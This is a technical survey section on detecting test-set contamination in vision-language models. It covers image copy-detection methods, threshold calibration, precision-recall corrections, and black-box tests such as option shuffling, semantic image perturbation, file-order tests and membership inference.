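Newer models do even better without images. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models without images on 18 benchmarks and found an average accuracy of 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a test about diagrams. They dropped 40.7% of the 23,250 questions because models answered them too often from the text alone. After they also removed very easy and faulty questions, average scores were 20.3% lower. The ranking of 27 models hardly changed, because the discarded questions had mostly raised all the models' scores together.

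*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that four leading models from 2025 kept, on average, 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. This figure somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On a test with four options per question, a model that normally scores 80% would keep 31% of its accuracy by choosing at random.

They trained a small text-only model on the public training questions for ReXVQA, a test about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On the held-out test questions, it beat the leading image-text models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its underlying language model came out a year before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. It had probably learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written.

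*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang et al., 2025) measured such patterns by splitting a benchmark into five parts, training a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and testing it on the fifth, until every part had been tested. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning in videos, the training raised the model's score by 17.9 points. More than half of the benchmark's counting questions have the answer "2", so a model can do well on them without seeing the video or having trained on the question.

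On MMMU the same training made almost no difference, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without images. Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mostly relied on knowledge from its earlier training. That knowledge could include memorised MMMU questions, which their method can't distinguish from general knowledge. Asadi and colleagues found that giving a model the benchmark's name raised its accuracy, which might reflect memorised questions or familiarity with the benchmark's style. Separating memorisation from these other explanations requires a test designed to detect it, such as MM-Detect by Song and colleagues.

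Some benchmarks do require an image. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) found that seven open models fell to nearly chance level on three benchmarks without the images. But when only the object in question was blacked out, most models still usually said it was there. On POPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture, one model's rate of "yes" answers fell only from 96% to 90%. Lan and colleagues think the rest of the scene gave the models enough clues, as a baseball game suggests a glove. A model that remembered the original photograph could give the same answers, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

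## Finding copies when the training images can be searched

To count the test images in a training corpus, a team has to recognise copies that other people have altered. A person would recognise the poster shop's trimmed copy of the fishing boat photograph at once, but a search program might not. Programs differ in which altered copies they can find, which helps explain why Ramos and colleagues found more matches in LAION-400M than Cherti and colleagues did.

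### Hashes of files and of pictures

A file hash is a short code calculated from every byte of a file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single byte gives a completely different one. Comparing hashes is very fast and practically never produces a false match. Gadre and colleagues publish a hash for every image in CommonPool, so that people who download the images later can tell whether somebody has replaced one.

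File hashes are too strict for finding copies on the web, because saving a picture in another format changes the hash. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *CaseScope*, when they built a benchmark from a teaching library of microscope images. The library had 3,291 image files with 2,586 different hashes. A further search for re-encoded, resized and recoloured copies left 2,512 distinct pictures, so the hashes had missed about a tenth of the extra copies. They would probably miss a larger share on the web, where sites routinely resize and recompress pictures.

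A perceptual hash is instead calculated from how a picture looks. The common version, pHash, shrinks the picture to a small grey square and breaks it into patterns of light and dark, from broad to fine. It keeps only the broadest patterns and records each as a 1 or a 0, depending on its strength. The number of digits that differ between two hashes, known as the Hamming distance, measures how different the pictures look. Recompression and resizing mainly affect fine detail, so they change few digits. Cherti and colleagues used pHash to search LAION-400M.

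Crops and flips are harder for pHash because they move the broad patterns. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026), which describes a dataset for training image generators, reports that the distance between a picture and its edited copy can be as large as the distance between unrelated pictures, in which case no cut-off separates the copies from the rest. It also lists colour shifts as a weakness, but Zhang and colleagues often found recoloured copies with a distance of zero. Since pHash works on a grey version of the picture, the result probably depends on whether the edit changes the pattern of brightness.

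The MONET team's figures give some idea of how much pHash misses. After removing repeated URLs and pHash matches, they had about 117 million images. A stronger detector then found another 5.2 million near-duplicates, or 4.5%.

### Embeddings from general image models

A cropped photograph still shows mostly the same things, so its embedding usually stays close to the original's. Ramos and colleagues tested how well edited photographs could be matched to their originals using embeddings from CLIP, DINOv2 (which learns from images without captions) and a ResNet trained on ImageNet. They edited 5,000 photographs from Flickr30k in various ways and, for each edited copy, searched all 31,783 originals for the closest embedding.

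Every encoder found the right original when the photograph was unedited. CLIP performed well on crops, horizontal flips, resizing and added noise. DINOv2 performed best on colour changes but did worse on crops, flips and rotations. Ramos and colleagues describe these three as the most common changes when datasets share a picture. DatologyAI's joint image-and-text rule compares images with DINOv2 before it checks their text, so it may miss some cropped copies at the first step.

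These encoders place pictures of similar things close together, whether or not one is a copy of the other. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Roy and colleagues, 2022) defines copies as images that come from the same two-dimensional source image. Under this definition, two photographs of a dog taken a second apart are not copies, and neither are the soft leaks in LAION that show the same subject in a different pose.

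### Models trained to find copies

Pizzi and colleagues built an encoder called SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection) for this narrower task. During training, they made two edited versions of each image, and the encoder learned to give the two versions similar embeddings and to keep the embeddings of different images apart. The edits included crops, flips, blur, colour changes, rotations, JPEG compression, and added text and emoji. They also blended some pairs of images or pasted part of one into another, to imitate partial copies. The encoder learns to ignore only the kinds of edits used in training.

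Training also pushes each embedding away from its nearest neighbour among the other images. If zᵢ is the embedding of image i, this part of the training minimises

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log minⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖,

where N is the number of images and j runs over the embeddings that come from other source images. The logarithm changes fastest near zero, so the push is strongest between embeddings that almost coincide. Distances between unrelated pictures become more uniform, which makes it easier to use one threshold for every kind of picture. In an early experiment, giving this term more weight improved copy detection but lowered accuracy on ImageNet. An encoder that is good at recognising what a picture shows is therefore not necessarily good at finding copies.

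Facebook ran a contest in 2021 to encourage work on the problem. *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (2022) describes DISC2021, the public benchmark that the organisers introduced. It has a million reference images and 50,000 query images, 10,000 of which are edited copies of a reference image. *Contrastive Learning with Large Memory Bank and Negative Embedding Subtraction* (Yokoo, 2021) presents the model that won the contest's descriptor track. This model was also trained on deliberately edited images.

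Gadre and colleagues used Yokoo's model to remove test images from CommonPool. They first compared it with CLIP on image edits common online, using about 140,000 test images and 560,000 unrelated pictures from LAION. Yokoo's model did better on almost every edit. With thresholds loose enough to catch most copies, CLIP would have removed more than twice as much data as Yokoo's model.

| Detector | Edits it usually copes with | Main weaknesses |
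|---|---|---|
| File hash | None | Any change to the file |
| pHash | Recompression, resizing | Crops, flips, some colour changes |
| CLIP | Crops, horizontal flips, resizing, noise | Different pictures of similar things |
| DINOv2 | Colour changes | Crops, flips, rotations |
| SSCD | Crops, flips, colour shifts, watermarks | Different charts made from one template |
| Yokoo's model | Recompression, overlays, colour changes, artistic effects | Extreme stretching or squashing |

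### Searching hundreds of millions of images

Checking each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs against all 407 million images in LAION-400M would take about 20 trillion comparisons. Most teams use approximate nearest-neighbour search instead, often with the Faiss software library. A typical index groups similar training embeddings in advance, so the program searches only the few groups closest to each test image. *Relational Self-supervised Distillation with Compact Descriptors for Image Copy Detection* (2024) proposes shorter embeddings as another way to reduce the computation.

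Approximate search skips some groups of embeddings, so it can miss a copy that the detector would have recognised. Ramos and colleagues had poor results with a single index for all of LAION, so they built a separate index for every million images.

They also found that LAION's published embeddings didn't fully match those from OpenAI's CLIP code, so they had to correct this by changing how they resized the test images. With a threshold of 0.98, even a small mismatch could make the search miss an identical picture. Their accuracy tests used a direct search of 31,783 photographs, so the results don't account for copies missed because of indexing.

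### How the threshold changes the result

A search returns the most similar training image for every test image, even when the corpus contains no copy, so the team has to decide how similar two images must be to count as a match. Ramos and colleagues chose their thresholds using the edited Flickr30k photographs.

| Cosine threshold | Unedited copies found | Edited copies found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
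| 0.98, for hard leaks | 100% | 8% | None |
| 0.95, for soft leaks | 100% | 16% | At most about one in 4.8 million pairs |

CLIP often ranked the right original first even when its similarity to the edited copy was below 0.95. A search at that threshold would discard those matches. The 16% figure is probably too low for the web, because the edits included inverted colours and 45-degree rotations, which shops and blogs rarely apply. A search for lightly trimmed or resized copies would probably find a larger share.

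The false-match rate is also hard to apply to another corpus. Each test photograph forms 407 million pairs with the images in LAION, so a rate of one false match in 4.8 million pairs would give it about 85 false matches. The real rate in LAION must be far lower, since more than 98% of Flickr30k's photographs had no match there. Flickr30k probably contains more pairs of similar photographs for its size than LAION does, such as several pictures from one event.

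Cosine similarity thresholds are not comparable across encoders. On the contest's images, the threshold at which 90% of matches are real is about 0.60 for Yokoo's model, 0.75 for SSCD and 0.96 for CLIP.

Teams also choose different thresholds for the same encoder. Aubin and colleagues used SSCD at 0.75 for MONET. They inspected pairs at different levels of similarity and found that those above 0.75 were consistently near-duplicates. Wiedmann and colleagues used SSCD at 0.95 for FineVision to reduce false matches, so their search probably missed many edited copies that the MONET threshold would have caught. It still matched different charts made from the same template, so a threshold can be stricter than necessary for photographs but too loose for charts.

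### From flagged images to real copies

At a given threshold, a detector's precision is the share of flagged images that are real copies, and its recall is the share of real copies that it flags. Gadre and colleagues measured a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8 for Yokoo's model at their chosen threshold. CLIP reached the same precision only at a threshold where its recall was 0.02. With Yokoo's model, they flagged about 2.8% of the samples they had downloaded for CommonPool.

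If a search flags a share q of the images, then q × precision is the share that are real copies it found. Dividing by recall adds the copies it missed:

true rate = q × precision / recall.

With a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8, a flagged rate of 2% implies a true rate of 2% × 0.9 / 0.8 = 2.25%. The same calculation turns DataComp's 2.8% into 3.15%.

This correction assumes that precision is the same in the corpus as in the contest, but precision depends on how common copies are. In DISC2021, one query in five is a copy. If Gadre and colleagues measured precision and recall on that mix, the detector would flag 8,000 of the 10,000 copies and about 889 of the 40,000 other images. Its false-alarm rate, f, would then be 2.22%. Copies of test images are much rarer in a web corpus, so false alarms could make up most of the flagged images. If T is the true rate, then

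q = recall × T + f × (1 − T),

and therefore

T = (q − f) / (recall − f).

If q is 2.8%, recall is 0.8 and f is 2.22%, the true rate is only about 0.7%, and about one flagged image in five is a real copy. In the example with a flagged rate of 2%, false alarms alone could account for every flag.

The false-alarm rate evidently varies between corpora. Metzger (2023), in *Training CLIP models on Data from Scientific Papers*, used the same model, threshold and tests on figures from scientific papers. The search flagged 0.7% of figures from arXiv, a repository of research papers, and 0.4% of those from PubMed Central, a biomedical archive. Even if every flag was wrong, the false-alarm rate was well below 2.22%. But the rate may be higher for ordinary web pictures, because graphs and diagrams look unlike most test photographs.

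The true rate in CommonPool's downloads could therefore be anywhere from about 0.7% to a little over 3%. Inspecting a hundred randomly chosen matches would narrow this range considerably, because it would easily distinguish a precision of 20% from one of 90%.

### Similar scans of different patients

In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) searched 1.85 million figures from biomedical papers for images from SLAKE, a test with questions about medical scans. They used a smaller and a larger version of SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP. They inspected the matches and found that almost none were copies.

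To set the thresholds, they took 5,000 figures from the corpus and measured how similar each was to its nearest neighbour there. For each encoder, they chose the cosine similarity that only 1% of these figures exceeded, about 0.982 for the smaller encoder and 0.985 for the larger. They then ran the same search on three control sets: scans from VQA-RAD (another radiology test), paintings, and everyday photographs.

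| Images | Flagged with the smaller encoder | Flagged with the larger encoder |
|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 19.8% | 4.2% |
| VQA-RAD | 4.88% | 0.89% |
| 2,000 paintings | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 everyday photographs | 0% | 0% |

The two encoders gave very different rates for SLAKE, although the team had calibrated both in the same way. The rates are also based on few images. The smaller encoder flagged 19 distinct images and the larger one 4, which implies that the SLAKE test set has only about 96 images.

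Xu and colleagues inspected all 20 images that at least one encoder had flagged. In 19 cases, the matching figure was the same kind of scan from the same angle, but of a different patient. The remaining pair was ambiguous, so at most one flagged image, or about 1% of the test set, was a real copy. Some figures were also the closest match for two different SLAKE images, which would be unlikely if the matches were copies. The researchers did the inspection themselves and note that a radiologist could judge the matches more reliably.

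Frontal chest X-rays look much alike, so a general encoder gives different patients' X-rays very similar embeddings. The paintings and photographs could not reveal this because they look nothing like medical scans. VQA-RAD was a more useful control. Xu and colleagues regarded its scans as clean, but the smaller encoder flagged nearly 5% of them, about five times the intended rate.

They also checked whether four vision-language models gave the correct answers a higher probability on questions about the flagged images. The differences were small and went in both directions. The smallest was about the same size as the difference for BLIP-2, an older general model with no known training on medical questions. The similar scans therefore gave the models no detectable advantage.

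### Confirming matches pixel by pixel

Large copy-detection systems often confirm the candidates from an embedding search with a second, more detailed comparison. Zhang and colleagues needed this second step for *CaseScope* because views of different parts of the same lesion often have a cosine similarity above 0.985. They inspected 22 pairs from their own library that scored above 0.985 and that only the embeddings had matched, and 20 showed different views.

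Their benchmark combines the teaching library with images from published atlases. In November 2026, they reported a search for its 5,254 images among 228,899 public pathology images. For each benchmark image, they used a version of CLIP trained on pathology to find up to five neighbours with a similarity of at least 0.93. They then compared perceptual hashes and calculated the pixel correlation, which measures how well the light and dark areas of two pictures line up. Different views of a lesion have a correlation near zero, even when their embeddings are almost the same.

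The search confirmed no copies. Looser rules flagged 120 of the benchmark images, but visual inspection showed different tissue in every case.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a search comparing whole images would miss a benchmark image that appears only as a crop of a larger published figure. The full figure's embedding may differ too much from the crop's for the figure to make the shortlist. Even if the figure is shortlisted, its pixels won't line up with the crop's, so the confirmation step would probably reject the match. Searching for parts of each figure separately would help, but would require many more comparisons.

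The search is much less likely to have missed whole-image copies. If it had an independent chance r of finding each copy, its chance of missing all k copies would be (1 − r)ᵏ. Even if r were only 0.1, the chance of missing all of 29 copies, about 0.6% of the benchmark, would be below 5%. The search could still have missed many crops, because r may be close to zero for them.

The result also applies only to the collections that Zhang and colleagues searched, which consisted mostly of figure panels from PubMed Central papers. The models they tested may have learned from other sources, including the published atlases that supplied some of the benchmark's images.

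### What an overlap rate can tell you

A reported overlap rate is the share of images that one search flagged. It is a lower bound on the share of copies only if nearly all the flagged images are copies, and an upper bound only if the search missed very few copies. The LAION search by Ramos and colleagues may have erred in both directions, because its threshold excluded many edited copies but let through some different pictures of the same subject.

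Rates are easier to compare when the detector, threshold and test images are the same, as they are for CommonPool's 2.8% and Metzger's 0.7% and 0.4%. Metzger's lower rates suggest that scientific figures contain fewer copies of the test images, or at least fewer pictures that the detector mistakes for copies.

Like FineVision's match rates, DataComp's 2.8% is a share of the training images, about 470 million of 16.8 billion downloaded samples. Its tests have only about 700,000 images, so there was an average of about 670 flagged samples per test image. A few popular or very plain pictures probably account for many of the flagged samples, so the 2.8% gives little idea of how many test images leaked.

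To measure the recall of their whole search, teams could crop, resize and recompress a sample of test images, add them to the training collection, and count how many the search finds. Gadre and colleagues did a simple version of this check with ImageNet's training images, and their pipeline flagged all of them as duplicates. But those images were unedited, so the result is weak evidence of how well the pipeline finds cropped and altered copies, which are the hardest to find.

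## Testing a model whose training data are secret

When a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders can't search the data for copies of test images. They can only give the model inputs and study its outputs. These include its answers and, for some models, the probabilities it assigns to words or the embeddings it computes.

| Method | What the tester compares | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
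| MM-Detect | Accuracy before and after reordering the options or rewording a caption | Memorised option order or wording |
| Semantic perturbation | Accuracy on the original pictures and on altered ones with a different answer | A memorised answer to a question about a picture |
| Order test | The probability of a benchmark file in its published order and in shuffled orders | Training on the file itself |
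| Membership inference | A score for one item and the scores of items the model has not seen | Training on that item, in principle |

A scraped copy of a test photograph usually has different text beside it, and none of these methods detects that kind of leak well.

### Shuffled options and reworded captions

Song and colleagues built MM-Detect on the idea that a memorised answer depends on details that shouldn't matter. In a multiple-choice question, the tester moves the right answer to another position. Suppose a question about a photograph offers (A) fox, (B) wolf and (C) dog, and the answer is B. The tester swaps the wolf and the dog and asks again. A model that recognised the wolf should now choose C, but one that only memorised the letter will choose B.

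For a captioning test, a translation program turns the reference caption into Chinese and back into English, which changes some of the wording. For example, "blue fishing boat on the beach" might become "blue fishing vessel on the beach". The tester hides a key word in each version, and the model fills the gap using the picture. A model that gets "boat" but not "vessel" may have memorised the original caption. But because the test accepts only an exact match, the model may also miss "vessel" just because it rates "boat" as more likely.

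The main measure is

Δ = accuracy after the change − accuracy before it,

in percentage points. A clearly negative Δ suggests contamination.

To check the method, Song and colleagues trained the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 with and without 1,340 test questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The clean model scored 61.4% before the shuffle and 61.5% after it. Three contaminated models, given the questions early, midway or late in training, scored between 69.4% and 71.5%, a gain of 8 to 10 points. The shuffle lowered their scores by only 2.1 to 3.4 points, apparently because the models had learned which answer was right and not just its letter. Δ can therefore reveal a leak like this one, but it badly understates how much the leak raised scores.

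They then tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024. ScienceQA and MMStar are multiple-choice tests, and the other three have captions. The table gives Δ.

| Model | ScienceQA, training part | ScienceQA, test part | MMStar | COCO | NoCaps | Vintage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −1.1 | +1.3 | +2.8 | −0.6 | −2.4 | −0.7 |
| VILA1.5-3B | +0.6 | −0.5 | −1.0 | +1.4 | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | +2.5 | +0.1 | +3.3 | −1.9 | −1.4 | +0.3 |
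| fuyu-8b | +1.0 | −0.5 | −1.2 | +1.0 | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| idefics2-8b | −1.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 | −1.2 | −5.1 | −1.5 |
| Phi-3-vision | −0.1 | +0.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | −3.6 | −5.7 |
| Yi-VL-6B | +1.3 | +1.8 | +5.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | +0.9 |
| InternVL2-8B | −0.3 | +0.8 | +3.2 | −1.4 | −1.8 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.0 | −2.4 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4o | +0.1 | +0.6 | +1.9 | −3.7 | +0.9 | +2.1 |
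| Gemini-1.5-Pro | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −2.2 | +0.8 | −5.3 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | −5.3 | −2.4 | +0.1 | −2.7 | +0.7 | −2.2 |

Song and colleagues conclude that contamination is common, that commercial models have more of it, and that older benchmarks leak more than newer ones. Much of the table is too noisy to support these conclusions. They count any multiple-choice Δ of −0.2 or lower as at least a minor leak, which on the ScienceQA test questions is a net loss of three correct answers.

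The paper also reports how many answers went from right to wrong, which makes it possible to estimate the role of chance. On the ScienceQA test questions, Claude lost about 166 right answers after the shuffle and gained about 134. The net loss of 32 is less than two standard deviations. On the training questions, it lost 306 and gained about 200, a net loss far larger than chance would produce.

Yi-VL gains 5.2 points on MMStar when the answer options are shuffled. That change is also too large to be luck, and memorising the original order can't explain an improvement. Shuffling must affect accuracy in some other way, perhaps because a model favours certain letters, and that effect could also cause a drop. The claim about older benchmarks fits the multiple-choice results better than the caption results. Vintage, a collection of captioned artworks, was included for comparison because it is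 a recent benchmark, yet it has the largest drop in the table.

To find out when test data leaks into training, Song and colleagues gave MMStar questions without the images to six of the language models inside these systems. They told the models to answer "I don't know" when unsure. Accuracy ranged from 3.4% for Yi-6B to 25.6% for LLaMA2-7B, and they concluded that some leaks probably date from the text-only stage of training. They report in an appendix that the instruction suppresses guessing. But guessing among four options would give about 25%, so LLaMA2 may have followed the instruction less often. They also compared the benchmarks with what developers had published about their image-text training data. Models with a known or possible overlap usually showed clearer signs of contamination, so test data seems to leak in at the later stages too.

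Another detector, *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2026), often disagrees with MM-Detect. It measures how a model's error on a question changes when some of the question's words are replaced, deleted, repeated or swapped. It then uses a small neural network trained to recognise the pattern typical of models that have trained on the question. The paper tests four of the same models on three of the same benchmarks. If a leak means a negative Δ for MM-Detect and more than 10% flagged items for FiMMIA, the two methods disagree in five of the 12 cases, and another is exactly at 10%, although the paper describes the methods as almost entirely in agreement.

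### Changing the picture so that the answer changes

Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, alter the picture instead of the words. One of their examples is a photograph of a road with the question "What is the speed limit on this road?" and the options 25, 35 and 45. The sign shows 35. They produce a new version in four steps:

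1. They pick another option, 45, as the new right answer.
2. GPT-4o writes a detailed description of the scene in which that answer is right.
3. An image generator draws the described scene, following the outlines of the original photograph so that the layout stays the same.
4. A person discards the picture if the answer is unclear.

A model that reads the sign will answer 45, and one that memorised the original item will answer 35. The last step left 440 of the 765 items in RealWorldQA and 495 of the 1,500 in MMStar.

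Park and colleagues then contaminated two open models on purpose by training them on the benchmarks. These are the MMStar results for ordinary fine-tuning. In one pass, the model saw each test item once.

| Model | Original pictures | Altered pictures | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, clean | 37.78% | 69.29% | +31.51 |
| LLaVA-1.5, one pass | 41.82% | 33.33% | −8.49 |
| LLaVA-1.5, three passes | 50.71% | 36.97% | −13.74 |
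| Qwen2-VL, clean | 62.02% | 78.18% | +16.16 |
| Qwen2-VL, one pass | 89.90% | 60.40% | −29.50 |
| Qwen2-VL, three passes | 98.99% | 55.96% | −43.03 |

Both clean models improved on the altered pictures, and every contaminated model got worse. The same happened with models fine-tuned using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, and with models trained on reworded questions. The test also worked on NaturalBench, which has pairs of real photographs with different answers. Contaminated models scored 20 to 46 points lower on the matching photographs than on the ones they had trained on, while the clean model's score barely changed.

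The altered pictures are evidently much easier than the originals, since clean LLaVA scores over 31 points higher on them. A leak must therefore have a large effect before accuracy falls between the originals and the altered pictures. Suppose a leak raised LLaVA's score on the originals by 10 points but didn't change its score on the altered pictures. Its accuracy would still rise from about 48% to 69%, and the method would classify it as clean. The method detected the contaminated models mostly because training on the benchmark made them worse at the altered pictures. LLaVA's accuracy on those fell from 69% to 33% after a single training pass.

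A more diluted leak gave a much weaker signal. Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into a training set of 665,000 other examples and trained LLaVA on it once. Its accuracy fell from 51.82% on the originals to 50.00% on the altered pictures, a difference of eight questions out of 440. A clean model's accuracy rose from 52.05% to 56.36%. This counts as a detection under their method, but a difference of eight questions could easily be chance. The leak also hadn't raised the score on the originals, so there was no inflation to find.

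None of eight earlier methods reliably detected all the contaminated models. CircularEval rotates the options and accepts an answer only if the model is right every time, which should expose a memorised letter. Under this stricter rule, the accuracy of a LLaVA model contaminated by three passes of LoRA training rose by 1.22 points, while the clean model's fell by 11.72. Choice confusion makes the test easier by replacing the wrong options with answers to unrelated questions. Contaminated LLaVA models gained 1 to 21 points, less than the clean model's 34, but a tester without the clean model would have seen only an improvement.

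Park and colleagues also list MM-Detect's option shuffling among the methods that fail, although it worked on the models that Song and colleagues contaminated. The conflict is partly over what counts as success, since Park and colleagues want a signal that grows with the number of training passes and needs no clean model as a reference.

Altering a picture and checking whether the model still gives the memorised answer can miss contamination from web data. The test needs questions that can be answered only from the picture. A photograph scraped with the alt text "our drive to Leeds" doesn't teach the model the speed limit on a sign in the picture, so the model has no memorised answer to give when the sign is altered.

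### Remembering the order of a file

A benchmark file lists its items in a fixed but usually arbitrary order. A language model trained on the file may memorize that order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) bases a statistical test for contamination on this effect.

Suppose a file has questions about a bridge, a violin and a goat, in that order. The tester joins them into one text and records the probability that the model assigns to it. Then the tester does the same for goat, bridge, violin and for other random orders. A real test uses hundreds of questions, so that there are enough possible orders. With m random orders,

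p = (number of random orders more probable than the published order + 1) / (m + 1).

If the tester tries 99 random orders and none is more probable than the published one, p = 1/100 = 0.01. If 30 are more probable, p = 31/100 = 0.31. For a model that never trained on the file, every order is equally likely to rank first, so p would be 0.01 or lower only 1% of the time. This holds only if the published order is arbitrary.

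With m shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so strong evidence requires many shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore developed a faster version that splits the file into parts, usually 50. In each part, it compares the score of the published order with the average score of the shuffled orders, then it combines the comparisons with a t-test.

They tried both versions on a language model trained with ten test sets hidden in its data, most with about 1,000 questions. Both versions detected all seven sets that appeared ten times or more, but neither detected the three that appeared once. Further experiments showed that a set had to appear about four times to be detected. They found little sign of contamination in well-known open models of the time, such as LLaMA 2 and Mistral.

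The order test could therefore catch a benchmark file that several websites host and a scraper collects repeatedly. It can't detect test photographs that each appear on a separate blog, even if there are a thousand of them. A model might memorise each photograph and its alt text perfectly, but the blog pages don't show which items come before and after it in the benchmark, so the model would give the published order no higher probability than any other. Oren and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot rule out training on the sources from which a benchmark was built. The test also doesn't work on CLIP, which doesn't assign probabilities to sequences of words.

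### Judging one item at a time

Membership inference tries to judge whether a single item was in the training corpus. It gives each item a score that should be higher for members (items in the corpus) than for non-members. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect.

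For text, a common score is Min-K%++. Its predecessor, Min-K%, came from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023). It looks only at the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model found least probable, typically the lowest 20%. Unfamiliar text usually contains a few surprising words, whereas memorised text should contain fewer. Min-K%++ also allows for how predictable each position in the text is. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) gives the score of a token x as

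z = (log p(x) − μ) / σ,

where p(x) is the probability that the model gave to x, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of log p over all the tokens it could have chosen, weighted by their probabilities. The score of the whole text is the average of its lowest K% of z values.

Suppose that after "fishing boat on the" a model gives "beach" a probability of 50%, and "water" and "quay" 25% each. The logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −1.39, so μ is −1.04 and σ is 0.35. As the next token, "beach" would score +1 and "quay" would score −1. For a caption of ten tokens with K = 20, the tester averages the two lowest scores.

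The original Min-K% had an average AUC of 72% on WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia texts about events. But *PDR* (2026) explains that WikiMIA separates members from non-members by date. The non-members are about newer events, so a program that searches for recent years and names could identify many of them without using the model.

MIMIR, a later benchmark, takes both members and non-members from the same source. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports AUCs of 50.3% to 54.2% for Min-K%++ on MIMIR's scraped web pages, across five model sizes. Min-K%++ did much better on computer code, with AUCs of up to 81.5%. *Con-ReCall* (2024) reports similarly poor results on web pages. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of the non-members, Min-K%++ found at most 5.9% of the members, hardly more than the 5% that random flagging would find.

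### Attacks on CLIP

The simplest attack on CLIP classifies a pair as a member of the training set if the cosine similarity of its image and text is above some threshold, because training increases that similarity. Several published attacks of this kind seemed to work very well, but Gomez (2026), in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, suspected that they mostly detected which dataset a pair came from.

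Researchers had typically taken members from LAION-400M and non-members from other collections, such as COCO and Conceptual Captions, whose captions have a different style. Gomez trained a classifier that uses only the captions and never queries CLIP. It separated these members from non-members with an AUC of 98.4%, higher than most of the attacks.

He then built a fairer test by training a CLIP model on 400 million pairs from CommonPool and holding out other pairs from the same shuffled collection.

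| Method | LAION against other datasets | Members and non-members from CommonPool |
|---|---|---|
| Captions only, no access to CLIP | 98.4% | 50.1% |
| Cosine similarity | 74.6–78.8% | 51.1% |
| Classifier trained on likely members | 92.0–94.1% | 50.1% |
| Loss and gradient, needs the model's weights | 86.7–88.9% | 53.5% |

The size of the training set explains much of the collapse. Gomez derives an upper limit, proportional to T/N, on the average similarity gap between members and non-members, where T is the number of passes over the data and N is the number of pairs. Each pair has less influence on the model as N grows. With T fixed at 32, the AUC of the similarity attack fell from 94.1% for 4 million pairs to 62.5% for 40 million and 51.1% for 400 million. An attack's success on a small model is therefore poor evidence that it will work on a commercial one.

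Mismatched datasets are a problem well beyond CLIP. Emelyanov and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell members from non-members by features such as image texture, again without querying any model. On a set of Flickr images for testing attacks on vision-language models, the classifiers reached an AUC of 99.1%, compared with 94.2% for the best published attack. On a set whose non-members came from an image generator, the figures were 99.9% and 84.0%. Some attacks beat the classifiers, including on LAION-MI, a set whose members and non-members differ little, but the best attack there found only 2.42% of the members at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

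Averaging over thousands of test images could reveal a tiny difference even when no single image gives a clear result. An auditor would need a comparison set that matches the test images in age, source and style and that the model had certainly not seen. Such a set is hard to find for old Flickr photographs, which any scraper could have collected. The similarity attack also requires the text that was paired with the image in training, and an auditor usually has only the benchmark's caption.

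### A control model in the medical audit

Xu and colleagues, whose image search found similar scans but almost no copies, also looked for signs that models had trained on medical questions and answers. They tested the same four vision-language models on SLAKE, PathVQA and VQA-RAD, again with the non-medical BLIP-2 for comparison.

Min-K%++ at first seemed to reveal a leak. The measure for each question was the tested model's score minus the median score of the other models. On SLAKE, this difference exceeded 100 on about 24% of the questions for both CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision. The two models also had the same 25 questions with the highest scores, whereas two random lists of 25 would share fewer than one question on average. A shared source of training data seemed a plausible explanation.

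When the team added BLIP-2 to the comparison, it showed the same two signals. It exceeded the threshold on 19.8% of the questions, compared with 19.2% for CheXagent and 19.6% for LLaVA-OneVision, and its top 25 questions were identical to theirs.

The cause was a difference in how the models' scores behave. If e is how easy a question is and g is how strongly a model's scores respond to easiness, then, apart from a constant and noise,

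difference from the median = (g − median g of the other models) × e.

Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 scored low throughout SLAKE, which pulled the median down. The other models then stood out on every easy question, especially those with short fixed answers such as "yes" or "no". In a simulation without contamination, Xu and colleagues found that a model could exceed the threshold on 30.7% of questions.

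They also ran the order test with 10,000 shuffles, and used InstructBLIP, another general model, as an additional control.

| Model | p on SLAKE | p on PathVQA | p on VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0005 | 0.990 | 0.585 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.443 | 0.0020 | 0.120 |
| InternVL3 | 0.667 | 0.694 | 0.139 |
| CheXagent | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.952 |
| BLIP-2 (control) | 0.31 | 0.0016 | Not significant |
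| InstructBLIP (control) | 0.97 | 1.000 | 0.91 |

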